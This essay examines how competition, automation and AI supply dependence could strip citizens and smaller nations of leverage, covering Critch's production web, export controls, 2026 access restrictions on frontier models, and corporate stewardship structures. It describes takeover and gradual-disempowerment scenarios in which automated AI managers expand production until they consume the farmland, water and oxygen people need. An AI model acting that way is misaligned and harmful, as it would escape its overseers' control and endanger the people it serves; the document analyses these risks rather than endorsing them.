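A company with close competitors has less discretion than a singleton, and it may have to give up control of its own decisions to survive. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a story about a "production web" to show where this pressure could ultimately lead.

The story starts with software that helps managers run companies. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing. Eventually they can meet all their needs among themselves. They give their remaining workers generous retirement packages and replace them, and they switch to digital currencies because human banks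 are too slow.

People do well at first because goods are plentiful and very cheap. That makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since American antitrust cases mostly depend on whether consumers have been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep expanding production and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

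Critch tells the story three ways, and it ends the same way each time because competition rewards whoever automates next. In the second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and the stricter countries have to follow or decline. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company or fixing one AI system might not change the outcome.

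In this story, no human and no single AI system gains the leverage that citizens lose. Shareholders still own their shares and ministers are still in office, but neither group can change what the companies do.

Critch argues that these AI managers need not be misaligned, because boards would knowingly give up control. He is answering the objection that a manager that served its shareholders would have no reason to expand production for its own sake, and would warn the board about the danger and buy up drinking water if its owners were running short. In his account, a manager might warn that fewer meetings would lead to decisions the board liked less, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway because competitors had already stopped holding meetings. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they would fail to agree on it, and antitrust law might even forbid them to.

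This argument seems persuasive about control but less so about survival, because keeping people alive could be very cheap. Suppose two equally large blocs of countries earn 30 percent a year on whatever they reinvest. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1 percent of its returns on its people and therefore grows by 29.7 percent. The first bloc would take about 300 years to become twice as large as the second. If the second spent 40 percent of its returns on its people, the first would take only seven years. Competition therefore leaves room for a good deal of charity, especially in a rich economy. Close supervision is much more expensive, because a company that waits a day for human approval may lose the deal. Owners and citizens in a multipolar world could be comfortable long after they stopped making decisions, if someone still chose to pay for them.

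### What rivalry did to earlier states

Rivalry has also shaped how states treat their people. *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) examines how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. Historically, rivalry seems to favor ordinary people only when weapons make them useful, as when cheap iron let states arm mass infantry.

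Rivalry between states can help ordinary people, as it did in Prussia. Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, and the following year the government began to abolish serfdom, partly because reformers thought free peasants would fight harder for the state. France had shown what a mass army could do, and its neighbors had to respond.

In Poland, by contrast, rivalry between states eliminated the one that gave more people a say. Polish nobles elected their king, and any member of parliament could veto a decision, though serfs had neither right. The country struggled to raise taxes or a large army, and Russia, Prussia and Austria, whose monarchs shared much less power, divided it up between 1772 and 1795.

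Neither case involves anything like AI, and both countries had other problems. But they suggest that the effect of rivalry on citizens depends on which kind of state wins. If wars came to depend on robots and data centers, a government that spent its money on those would have an advantage over one that spent it on schools. The pressure to win wars, which once pushed Prussia to free its serfs, would then push states to neglect their citizens.

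### Would power stay distributed by default?

Optimists expect competition to protect people without much deliberate effort. Companies that compete for customers have to offer them good terms, people who dislike one country can move to another, and rivals have good reason to expose one another's abuses. They see the main danger as a government that takes control of AI to prevent concentrated power.

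80,000 Hours sets out several reasons for this optimism, though it doesn't share it. Using AI to do AI research might not speed the research up much, so no company would get far ahead. Progress might depend less on expensive training and more on how much computing power people use when they run a model, which would let more companies compete. Voters, journalists and today's elites would resist newcomers who tried to take their power. Even fear of misalignment could help, because a plotter who doesn't trust his AI may not dare to use it in a coup.

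These are good reasons to doubt that one company will take over the world. They are weaker evidence that citizens would keep their leverage, because many companies and governments can hold power while everyone else has none. Competition between AI suppliers would even make workers cheaper to replace.

The freedom to leave protects people mainly when governments need them. Roughly three million people left East Germany before 1961, many of them young and skilled, and the government built the Berlin Wall because it could not run the country without such workers. In 1980, Fidel Castro opened the port of Mariel and let about 125,000 Cubans leave, many of whom he was glad to lose. A government with an automated economy would have little reason to stop people from leaving, and other such governments would have little reason to let them in.

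Checks between rivals hold up better. A company that discovers a hidden loyalty in a competitor's military robots will probably tell someone, whether or not it cares about citizens. That makes a sudden coup harder, but it wouldn't stop every company in an industry from openly doing the same thing, as in the production web.

### When rivals would need citizens

Citizens could have a lot of leverage in a close contest even if they contributed very little. Suppose two rivals each have a strength of 100, and organized citizens could add 5 to either side. The side they join wins, so both sides should be willing to offer them a great deal. If the rivals' strengths are instead 100 and 120, citizens can't change the result, so neither side needs to offer them anything.

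AI weakens this kind of leverage in two ways. If each rival can cheaply buy another 5 units of robots, it won't pay citizens much more than the robots would cost. And as the robot forces grow, a fixed human contribution will decide the outcome less often. Two forces worth about 100 units could easily differ by less than 5, which would be rare for forces worth about 10,000.

Citizens have the most to gain from rivals who are evenly matched and still need something AI can't supply. In a democracy, that could be votes. A candidate in a close election needs the last few thousand voters no matter how many robots he has, as long as the army will accept the result. Companies also need land, power lines and building permits for data centers, which gives local voters some leverage as long as local officials still answer to them.

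A rival that wins outright may break its promises to the people who helped it, because it no longer needs them. They would then face the same problem as the British poor, whom the elite could have bought off with temporary handouts. They would need concessions that the winner could not easily take back, such as seats on the body that controls the AI. They would be better off in this respect if neither side ever won, because both would still need support.

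Rivals would have little need for citizens in a contest that depended mainly on chips, energy and automated weapons. Citizens would also gain little if the rivals reached an agreement, because two companies that divide a market, or two governments that divide the world, no longer have to compete for anyone's support.

### Alignment and competition together

Combining the two assumptions gives four outcomes. The table lists who would gain the leverage in each and scenarios that come close to it.

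| | One dominant power | Several competing powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment succeeds** | Whoever directs that power, probably a ruler or a small committee. Scenario: the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* | Owners of AI capital and governments, depending on who can tax or move the capital. Scenarios: Trammell and Patel's automated economy; Drago and Laine's intelligence curse |
| **Alignment fails** | One AI system, or several that act together. Scenario: the "race" ending of *AI 2027* | Many AI systems, with none in overall control. Scenarios: Critch's production web; Christiano's slow loss of control |

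Several scenarios don't fit neatly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, society can drift even if every AI system is obedient, so the leverage may go to nobody. The production web is similarly ambiguous, because Critch thinks it could happen even if each AI manager served its board fairly well. Both scenarios belong somewhere between the two rows on the right.

Scenarios also move from one cell to another. The "race" ending, for example, begins with two rival AI systems and ends with one. A multipolar world could become unipolar by treaty or conquest, and a single power could break up if its leaders fell out.

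The number of powers also depends on whose position you count from. A world of 20 automated dictatorships is multipolar for the dictators, who have to worry about one another, but a citizen who can't leave her country lives under a single power. Competition abroad may only give her ruler another reason to spend money on weapons instead of on her. Citizens under Drago and Laine's intelligence curse could be in the same position, even though it is in the right-hand column.

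The top-left cell could also include a world government that still answered to voters, which Bostrom's definition allows. Citizens would then keep a share of control even though only one power remained. They would have to secure that share before the contest ended, while at least one rival still needed them.

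## What happens to citizens of countries that do not build frontier AI?

The United States and China do nearly all the computing that goes into training frontier AI, according to the writer Dror Poleg, who used data up to August 2026. About a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries, and everyone else could lose leverage in two ways. If imported AI does their work, their own government needs them less. Their government also comes to depend on AI it can't make, so the foreign company that supplies it, or the state that licenses that company, gains leverage over their government.

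An American who loses her job to AI can still vote for officials who have authority over the AI companies, but a Brazilian's elected officials have to ask those companies or the US government for access to frontier AI.

### Where the work and the money go

Over the past half century, many poor countries have grown richer by exporting goods and services that rely on cheap labor. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse these gains. They expected it to reduce the need for labor and natural resources and to favor a few winners, mostly in rich countries. Countries that sell cheap labor would then lose customers, and countries that sell raw materials might too.

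Call centers and other outsourced office work earned the Philippines about $38 billion in 2024 and employed about 1.8 million people. If foreign banks and airlines gave half of this work to AI, the country would lose about $19 billion in export income, or about 4 percent of its GDP. Striking wouldn't help Filipino workers, because their customers would already have left. The government would lose the tax on their wages and couldn't make up for it by taxing data centers abroad.

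Importing AI would also bring benefits. Cheap medical advice is worth more in a country with one doctor for every 5,000 people than in one with a doctor for every 300. Korinek and Stiglitz describe policies that could help poor countries gain these benefits, and reforms of global economic governance that would share them more widely. But rich countries would have to agree to those reforms, and a country whose exports nobody needs has little to offer in return. The prediction about natural resources looks weaker for now, because data center builders are buying large amounts of copper and electricity.

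### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Rich countries could fall behind too. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. If countries all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more chips and robots, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

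Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how much size adds to growth. Suppose world output is 100 and k is 0.001. A group of countries with 60 percent of world output then initially grows at 6 percent a year, and everyone else at 4 percent. If the two sides don't trade, the larger one has 69 percent of world output after 10 years, 86 percent after 15 and 93 percent after 16. In the 17th year the formula gives infinite output, so it describes growth only until some physical limit slows it down.

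In this example, the smaller side's output nearly triples in 16 years, from 40 to 111, while its share of the world's output drops from 40 percent to 7. Its citizens could be much better off, but the leading side could more easily ignore their government.

The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the other three quarters traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it, so a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could be enough to raise the US share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

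Cutting off trade would hurt the leader at first, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to reinvent the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the most advanced chips. But if a sudden break reduced every country's output to a third, a leader that had produced more than half of total output would still produce more than half. If its economy then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in less than two years.

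Davidson is least sure whether the leading country could stop others from copying its technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories, most of which are in other countries. For example, it might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners might keep most of the gains. The US government could forbid such sales, but only at great cost to its own companies.

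A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human will know the secrets and foreign spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. The argument about spies is good, but it doesn't rule out copying by German factories, because anyone who buys an advanced robot can take it apart.

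America's allies also risk being shut out. If 51 of 100 equal economies shut out the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later shut out the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might prevent this, and he considers a group of democracies outgrowing authoritarian states the most likely version of his scenario. The countries left behind could catch up once the leader had reached the limits of technology, unless the leader had already claimed most of the resources in space. Those resources include nearly all of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth.

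### Relying on a supplier who can stop

A government can lose leverage to a foreign supplier long before anyone outgrows it. Suppose a foreign AI system is worth 100 a year to a government, a free model it could run on its own computers is worth 70, and switching would cost 10. The supplier can demand up to 40 before the government would do better to switch. If free models fell behind and were worth only 20, the supplier could demand up to 90. Nobody abroad can switch off a model that the government has downloaded, but the government still needs enough chips to run it.

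Replacing officials with foreign AI makes the problem worse, because the government loses the people it would have called on if the supplier cut off access.

Armies have the least time to find a substitute when a foreign supplier cuts them off. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. It resumed the day Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Military AI could create many more dependencies like this one. NATO has already used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with OpenAI on cyber defense, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. The head of the NATO agency involved said the experience would help it evaluate competing products. Considering alternatives is a sensible precaution, although many of the competitors are also American.

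### Who got the restricted models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organizations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about it. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test Mythos.

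Anthropic then wanted to include several dozen more organizations, but White House officials refused, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. The European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to ask for access. Japan did better by talking to Washington. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* says three Japanese banks reportedly got the model after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

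On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all its customers, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic thought the concern was about a way around Fable's safeguards and considered the finding minor.

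A US order restricted foreign access to American AI models more broadly than the government ever had before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington wouldn't use this leverage.

The US government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on June 26 (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026) and lifted the controls on June 30 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The order had cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, while the American firms Cisco and Dragos kept an earlier preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 by September, three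 months after Anthropic's selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

Governments without access to frontier AI are less able to find flaws in their own systems. Some organizations in Anthropic's pilot program reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). They counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how many were serious. When a company fixes widely used software, its users everywhere benefit. But a government's own systems stay unchecked unless someone with access to a good enough model examines them.

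Even close allies can't count on access to frontier models. In September, Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 but included similar American organizations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. It had also offered the EU its latest model when Anthropic would not, and it later formed partnerships with ENISA and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Google at first limited Gemini 4 Argon to approved cybersecurity partners and forbade them to share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. It opened the model to paying customers less than two weeks later, on October 13, according to البديل's *جيميني 4 أرغون* (2026).

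Most of these delays lasted weeks or months, and competition between suppliers probably helped shorten them. Competition would help less against a US government order that covered all three companies.

### What export controls on chips did

Controls on chips work more slowly than controls on models, because the chips a country already owns keep running. The United States has used chip controls mainly against China. The controls led to a pause in Nvidia's official sales there, and Huawei became China's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

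Huawei is a weak substitute for Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Smugglers have filled part of the gap. By Epoch AI's median estimate, they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

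The controls have kept China short of chips, but its best open model was only four to seven months behind in the British tests. A country without a company like Huawei would have much more trouble. About 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they had only marginal roles in AI.

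### What these countries can still withhold

Some countries make products that the leading AI countries still need. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it can't make the most advanced ones without machines from ASML, a Dutch company. The Dutch government could forbid ASML to ship them. That would limit how fast the United States could expand its computing power, but only after months or years, whereas Washington can have a model switched off in an afternoon. Washington could also retaliate against ASML directly, because the company makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

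Minerals can provide leverage if one country dominates the supply. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. It announced strict export controls on them in October 2025 and suspended the controls within weeks in return for lower US tariffs and a pause in some US export restrictions. Few countries have that much leverage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled after it stopped exports in February 2025. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and AI companies could manage with very little of it.

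Energy may be a better bargaining chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, warns that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build data centers in the United States, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. A country that hosts a data center gains some leverage over its owner because local police can enter the building, but hosting doesn't give the country the ability to build the models that run there.

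Foreign customers give their governments leverage mainly over AI companies, which want the revenue and may lobby the US government to keep allowing exports. Governments can also refuse to approve a product or to share data such as hospital records, but their citizens then go without the product's benefits. US allies can offer or withhold military bases and intelligence, though many of them rely on the United States for their defense.

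Most of these things would lose value as AI improved. A leader whose AI could design chip-making machines would no longer need the Dutch, so countries that want lasting guarantees would do best to bargain early.

### Building at home or banding together

One proposal is to own more AI hardware. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut Europe off if it owned a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power.

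Getting a meaningful share of the world's AI computing capacity would be expensive. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories," each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip did the work of two H100s, the four sites together would equal 800,000 H100s. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the sites would amount to less than 5 percent of it. If world capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3 times a year, that share would fall below half a percent within two years unless Europe kept building. Europe would also probably depend on Nvidia and TSMC for the chips.

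A country that could never train a frontier model could still benefit from being able to run a good open model on its own machines, because its government would have a fallback if a foreign supplier cut it off. But this reduces only the government's dependence on foreign suppliers. French clerks replaced by a French model would lose their leverage just as they would if the model were American.

Coalitions could achieve more than countries acting alone. In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, urged middle powers to work together on AI so they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together control much of what goes into an advanced chip. If the AI leader needs something from each of them, one determined member can keep up the pressure after the others have made private deals. A single holdout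 could not do this with energy or customers, which the leader can get from whichever country gives in first. Japan's success in getting its banks access to Mythos shows how tempting a private deal can be.

Allies could instead ask to share in the American lead. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, thinks Australia and other close intelligence partners should have priority access to the best US models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Anthropic is also considering Australia as a second location for data centers to train its models. This arrangement would benefit Australians as long as Washington honored it, but it would not help Indonesians or Nigerians.

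### Democracies and autocracies that fall behind

Voters in a democracy that fell behind in AI could still remove their government, but the next one would have to negotiate with the same suppliers. A party might win an election by promising better pensions, then have to spend the money on a foreign AI company's price increase. Democracies do have one advantage in these negotiations, which is that a prime minister who needs parliament's approval can credibly tell a supplier that parliament will reject humiliating terms.

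An autocrat could import surveillance systems and drones to replace police and soldiers he doesn't trust. His citizens would probably lose their leverage faster than people in a democracy, because no court or legislature could slow him down. But he would then depend on the supplier, which might be able to switch the systems off or see whom he was watching. He could arrest dismissed soldiers who plotted against him in his own country, but not a foreign supplier. He would be safer running an open model on his own computers.

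If democracies denied a dictator advanced AI altogether, he would still need workers and soldiers. His citizens would miss out on better medicine and cheaper goods, but they would have more leverage over him than they would in an automated dictatorship. Export controls could therefore protect them politically while making them poorer, and he would be able to blame the democracies for their poverty.

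### Could a foreign supplier protect people from their own government?

Dependence on a supplier could help citizens if the supplier refused to let their government use its technology against them. Companies have tried this before. In 1970, two Polaroid employees in Massachusetts learned that South Africa was using the company's instant cameras to make passbooks, the identity papers that Black South Africans had to carry. They started a campaign to boycott Polaroid, which left South Africa in 1977 after it emerged that its distributor had secretly kept selling to the government. The pass laws lasted another nine years because the government could take photographs without Polaroid.

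In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after press reports that the unit was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit had reportedly already moved the data elsewhere.

A supplier whose AI nobody could replace would have much more leverage than Polaroid or Microsoft had. It could sell a government an automated police force that would not fire on peaceful crowds, and the government would have to accept the condition or do without. But the supplier, or the state behind it, could also use that leverage to get a mining concession or a military base.

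People in other countries would have few ways to influence that choice. Anthropic opposed the Pentagon over mass surveillance, but its argument, as quoted by Harris and Cho, was about the rights of Americans. The campaign at Polaroid began with two employees who cared about strangers abroad, and the company took notice because it needed its workers and customers. An AI company with hardly any human staff would have fewer employees who could start such a campaign.

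## Could someone hold the power in trust for everyone?

A steward here means a person, body or AI system that holds power on behalf of people who can't enforce its duty to them. A supplier that refused to let a government use its AI against citizens would be those citizens' steward. Anthropic used the word when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, calling its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The mission is to develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but humanity can't fire the founders if they fail.

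### What keeps an ordinary trustee honest

An ordinary trustee also controls other people's property, but those people can take her to court. A judge can make her disclose her accounts, repay what she lost and step down. Suppose she could steal $1 million, but would lose $3 million in penalties and future earnings if a court found out. Even a selfish trustee would stay honest if the chance of discovery were above one in three. If nobody could sue her, people would have only her conscience to rely on.

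The US government has held land and money in trust for individual Native Americans since 1887. For much of that time the beneficiaries had little political power, and officials lost track of a lot of the money. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996, and the government settled for $3.4 billion in 2009. She succeeded because judges were willing to rule against the government and officials obeyed them.

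If AI replaced the officials who enforce court judgments, a steward might control the systems that would have to enforce a judgment against him. His beneficiaries would also have nothing left to withhold.

### Is a kind ruler enough?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a kind master may never receive an order she dislikes, but she has to keep him in a good mood, and he could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit thinks she isn't free, whereas on the more familiar view she is free for as long as her master leaves her alone. He thinks people can be free under laws, provided that they jointly control them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he adds that this control can't depend on the government's goodwill, and that it rests partly on people's readiness to resist. By that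 standard, people who depend on a steward aren't free, even if the steward treats them well.

Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so people whose master will almost certainly never interfere lose little of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* goes further. It treats the state as a service provider and argues that people need good government more than they need to do the governing themselves. If robots collected the trash better than people do, we would let them, and the essay argues that the same reasoning applies to the work of legislators and presidents.

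The case for expecting good outcomes from a steward depends heavily on whether people can remove a bad one. Suppose a good steward gives people a life worth 100 a year, an ordinary democracy one worth 70, and a bad steward one worth 10. If a good steward has a 2 percent chance each year of turning bad, and nobody can remove him, the expected yearly value drops below the democracy's after about 20 years. With a 0.1 percent chance, that takes about 400 years. But if people could replace a bad steward with a good one after five years on average, the expected yearly value would settle at about 92, even with the 2 percent risk. So someone who cares only about outcomes has nearly as much reason as Pettit to want a ruler whom people can remove.

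### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people it materially affects, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A translator who loses her work to Claude is one of the people affected, though that doesn't entitle her to sue.

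Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep its directors to the company's mission. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors. They hold a single share, which pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. One seat was empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

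The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to elect directors willing to do it. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). These limits make them a poor safeguard against an imminent dangerous release, though directors who know the trustees can replace them have a reason to listen.

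It is harder to say who can overrule the trustees. Lawyers who advised on the trust wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could, and that the majority required would grow over time. They said Anthropic saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment." A critical forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, noted that this majority wouldn't need the trustees' consent. The company and long-standing stockholders, who the post said could enforce the trust agreement, were largely the people the trust was supposed to restrain.

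The public offering gave the founders much more say. A company they own holds one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that this would be the first time they had extra voting power. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own only about a tenth of the stock between them. Their special share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days, but the trust's share never expires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders leave. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

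The clearest test of these arrangements so far came when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace.

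That is a reasonable argument, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic had much less to lose by keeping the promise. The trustees don't publish their discussions, so outsiders can't tell whether they agreed, objected or had little say. Mowshowitz reads the later pledges in the October filing the same way. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. But Anthropic gave up a great deal of business to keep its two restrictions on military use, so it doesn't abandon every principle that becomes expensive. Nobody could have predicted from the rules of the trust which commitment would survive.

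### OpenAI's foundation

The one time OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power, to dismiss the chief executive, it had to take him back. The board controlled the company and had no duty to investors. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them owned shares they had been about to sell at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

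The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but the employees could quit. If AI had been doing their work, threatening to quit would not have worked, and the board would probably have won. Automation could therefore make formal stewards much stronger, which is good only if they make the right decisions.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. The restructuring took effect that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company's shares and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

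The public's claim on the profits shrank. The old rules capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. If AI turns out to be as valuable as OpenAI hopes, that would have been most of the money. The Foundation now gets about a quarter, or somewhat more if the share price rises enough.

The attorneys general enforced OpenAI's charitable purpose, which the charity's beneficiaries can't do themselves. Both are elected, so voters had some influence over the outcome, even if few were thinking about OpenAI when they voted. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside enforcer. But although an attorney general can usually stop a charity from abandoning its purpose, they usually can't intervene just because it pursues that purpose badly.

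The Foundation's structure also makes independent oversight difficult. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were meant to supervise. Paul Christiano has since joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Speaking only for himself in a series of lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks they should probably slow down now. It is reassuring that someone with that view votes on OpenAI's safety practices, though he has only one vote.

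### Several democracies together

In his September 2026 interview with CBS, Amodei called for joint oversight by several elected governments and added that it would be "the work of years." He would not commit to handing over Anthropic itself, according to the exchange quoted in the newsletter Obsolete.

Joint oversight would protect people from one bad government. Suppose five democracies share control, any use of the AI against citizens needs three of them to agree, and each has a 10 percent chance of electing leaders who would abuse it. If those chances are independent, the chance of three or more abusive governments at once is less than 1 percent, but they probably aren't, because political movements spread across borders. Leaders who share control can also agree to abuse it together. *Against Against Handover* makes a similar argument about a single country, saying that if a president,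 a speaker and the military chiefs all had to approve orders to an automated army, they could jointly set up an oligarchy.

The stronger members might also leave. In August 1943, Britain and the United States secretly agreed that neither would use an atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent for Japan in July 1945. The next year, Congress passed a law that ended nearly all sharing of nuclear information, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its veto. The American government had needed British scientists and uranium from the Belgian Congo during the war, but needed Britain much less once it had working bombs. A country far ahead in AI might likewise stop consulting its partners.

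*Obsolete* objects that Amodei treats democratic control as if it can wait. He thinks powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027, and the oversight he describes would take years. No country's voters have decided whether they want companies to build a general substitute for human labor. Anthropic did ask about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles it trains Claude to follow, but the company decided what to do with their answers.

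Amodei may be right that legislatures are too slow to write those principles. But legislatures could still decide who has access to the most powerful models, and give their courts and auditors the right to inspect those models. Voters in the member countries could then replace the people in charge for as long as elections worked, while people in other countries would depend on those voters' goodwill.

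### Handing decisions to AI

AI itself could be the steward, and in November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about whether it should be. Dean Ball had named the idea that autumn in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views. He wrote that many AI insiders expect, but seldom say, that competition will end human control, after which people might live very well or matter less and less.

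The writer Ruxandra Teslo calls this transfer "Handover." EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) summarizes her account of an engineer at an AI lab who expected human authority to end after superintelligence arrived, and preferred that to extinction. Teslo objects that people could be safe and comfortable yet have little say in public decisions. Once they gave up oversight, they couldn't check whether the AI was still acting in their interests. A permanent transfer would also bind generations who never agreed to it.

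Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, made a similar objection on X: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted the industry to leave its "default path." The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, replied that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian favors a deal with China and a halt to training new frontier models, which would take the decision away from people like Wang.

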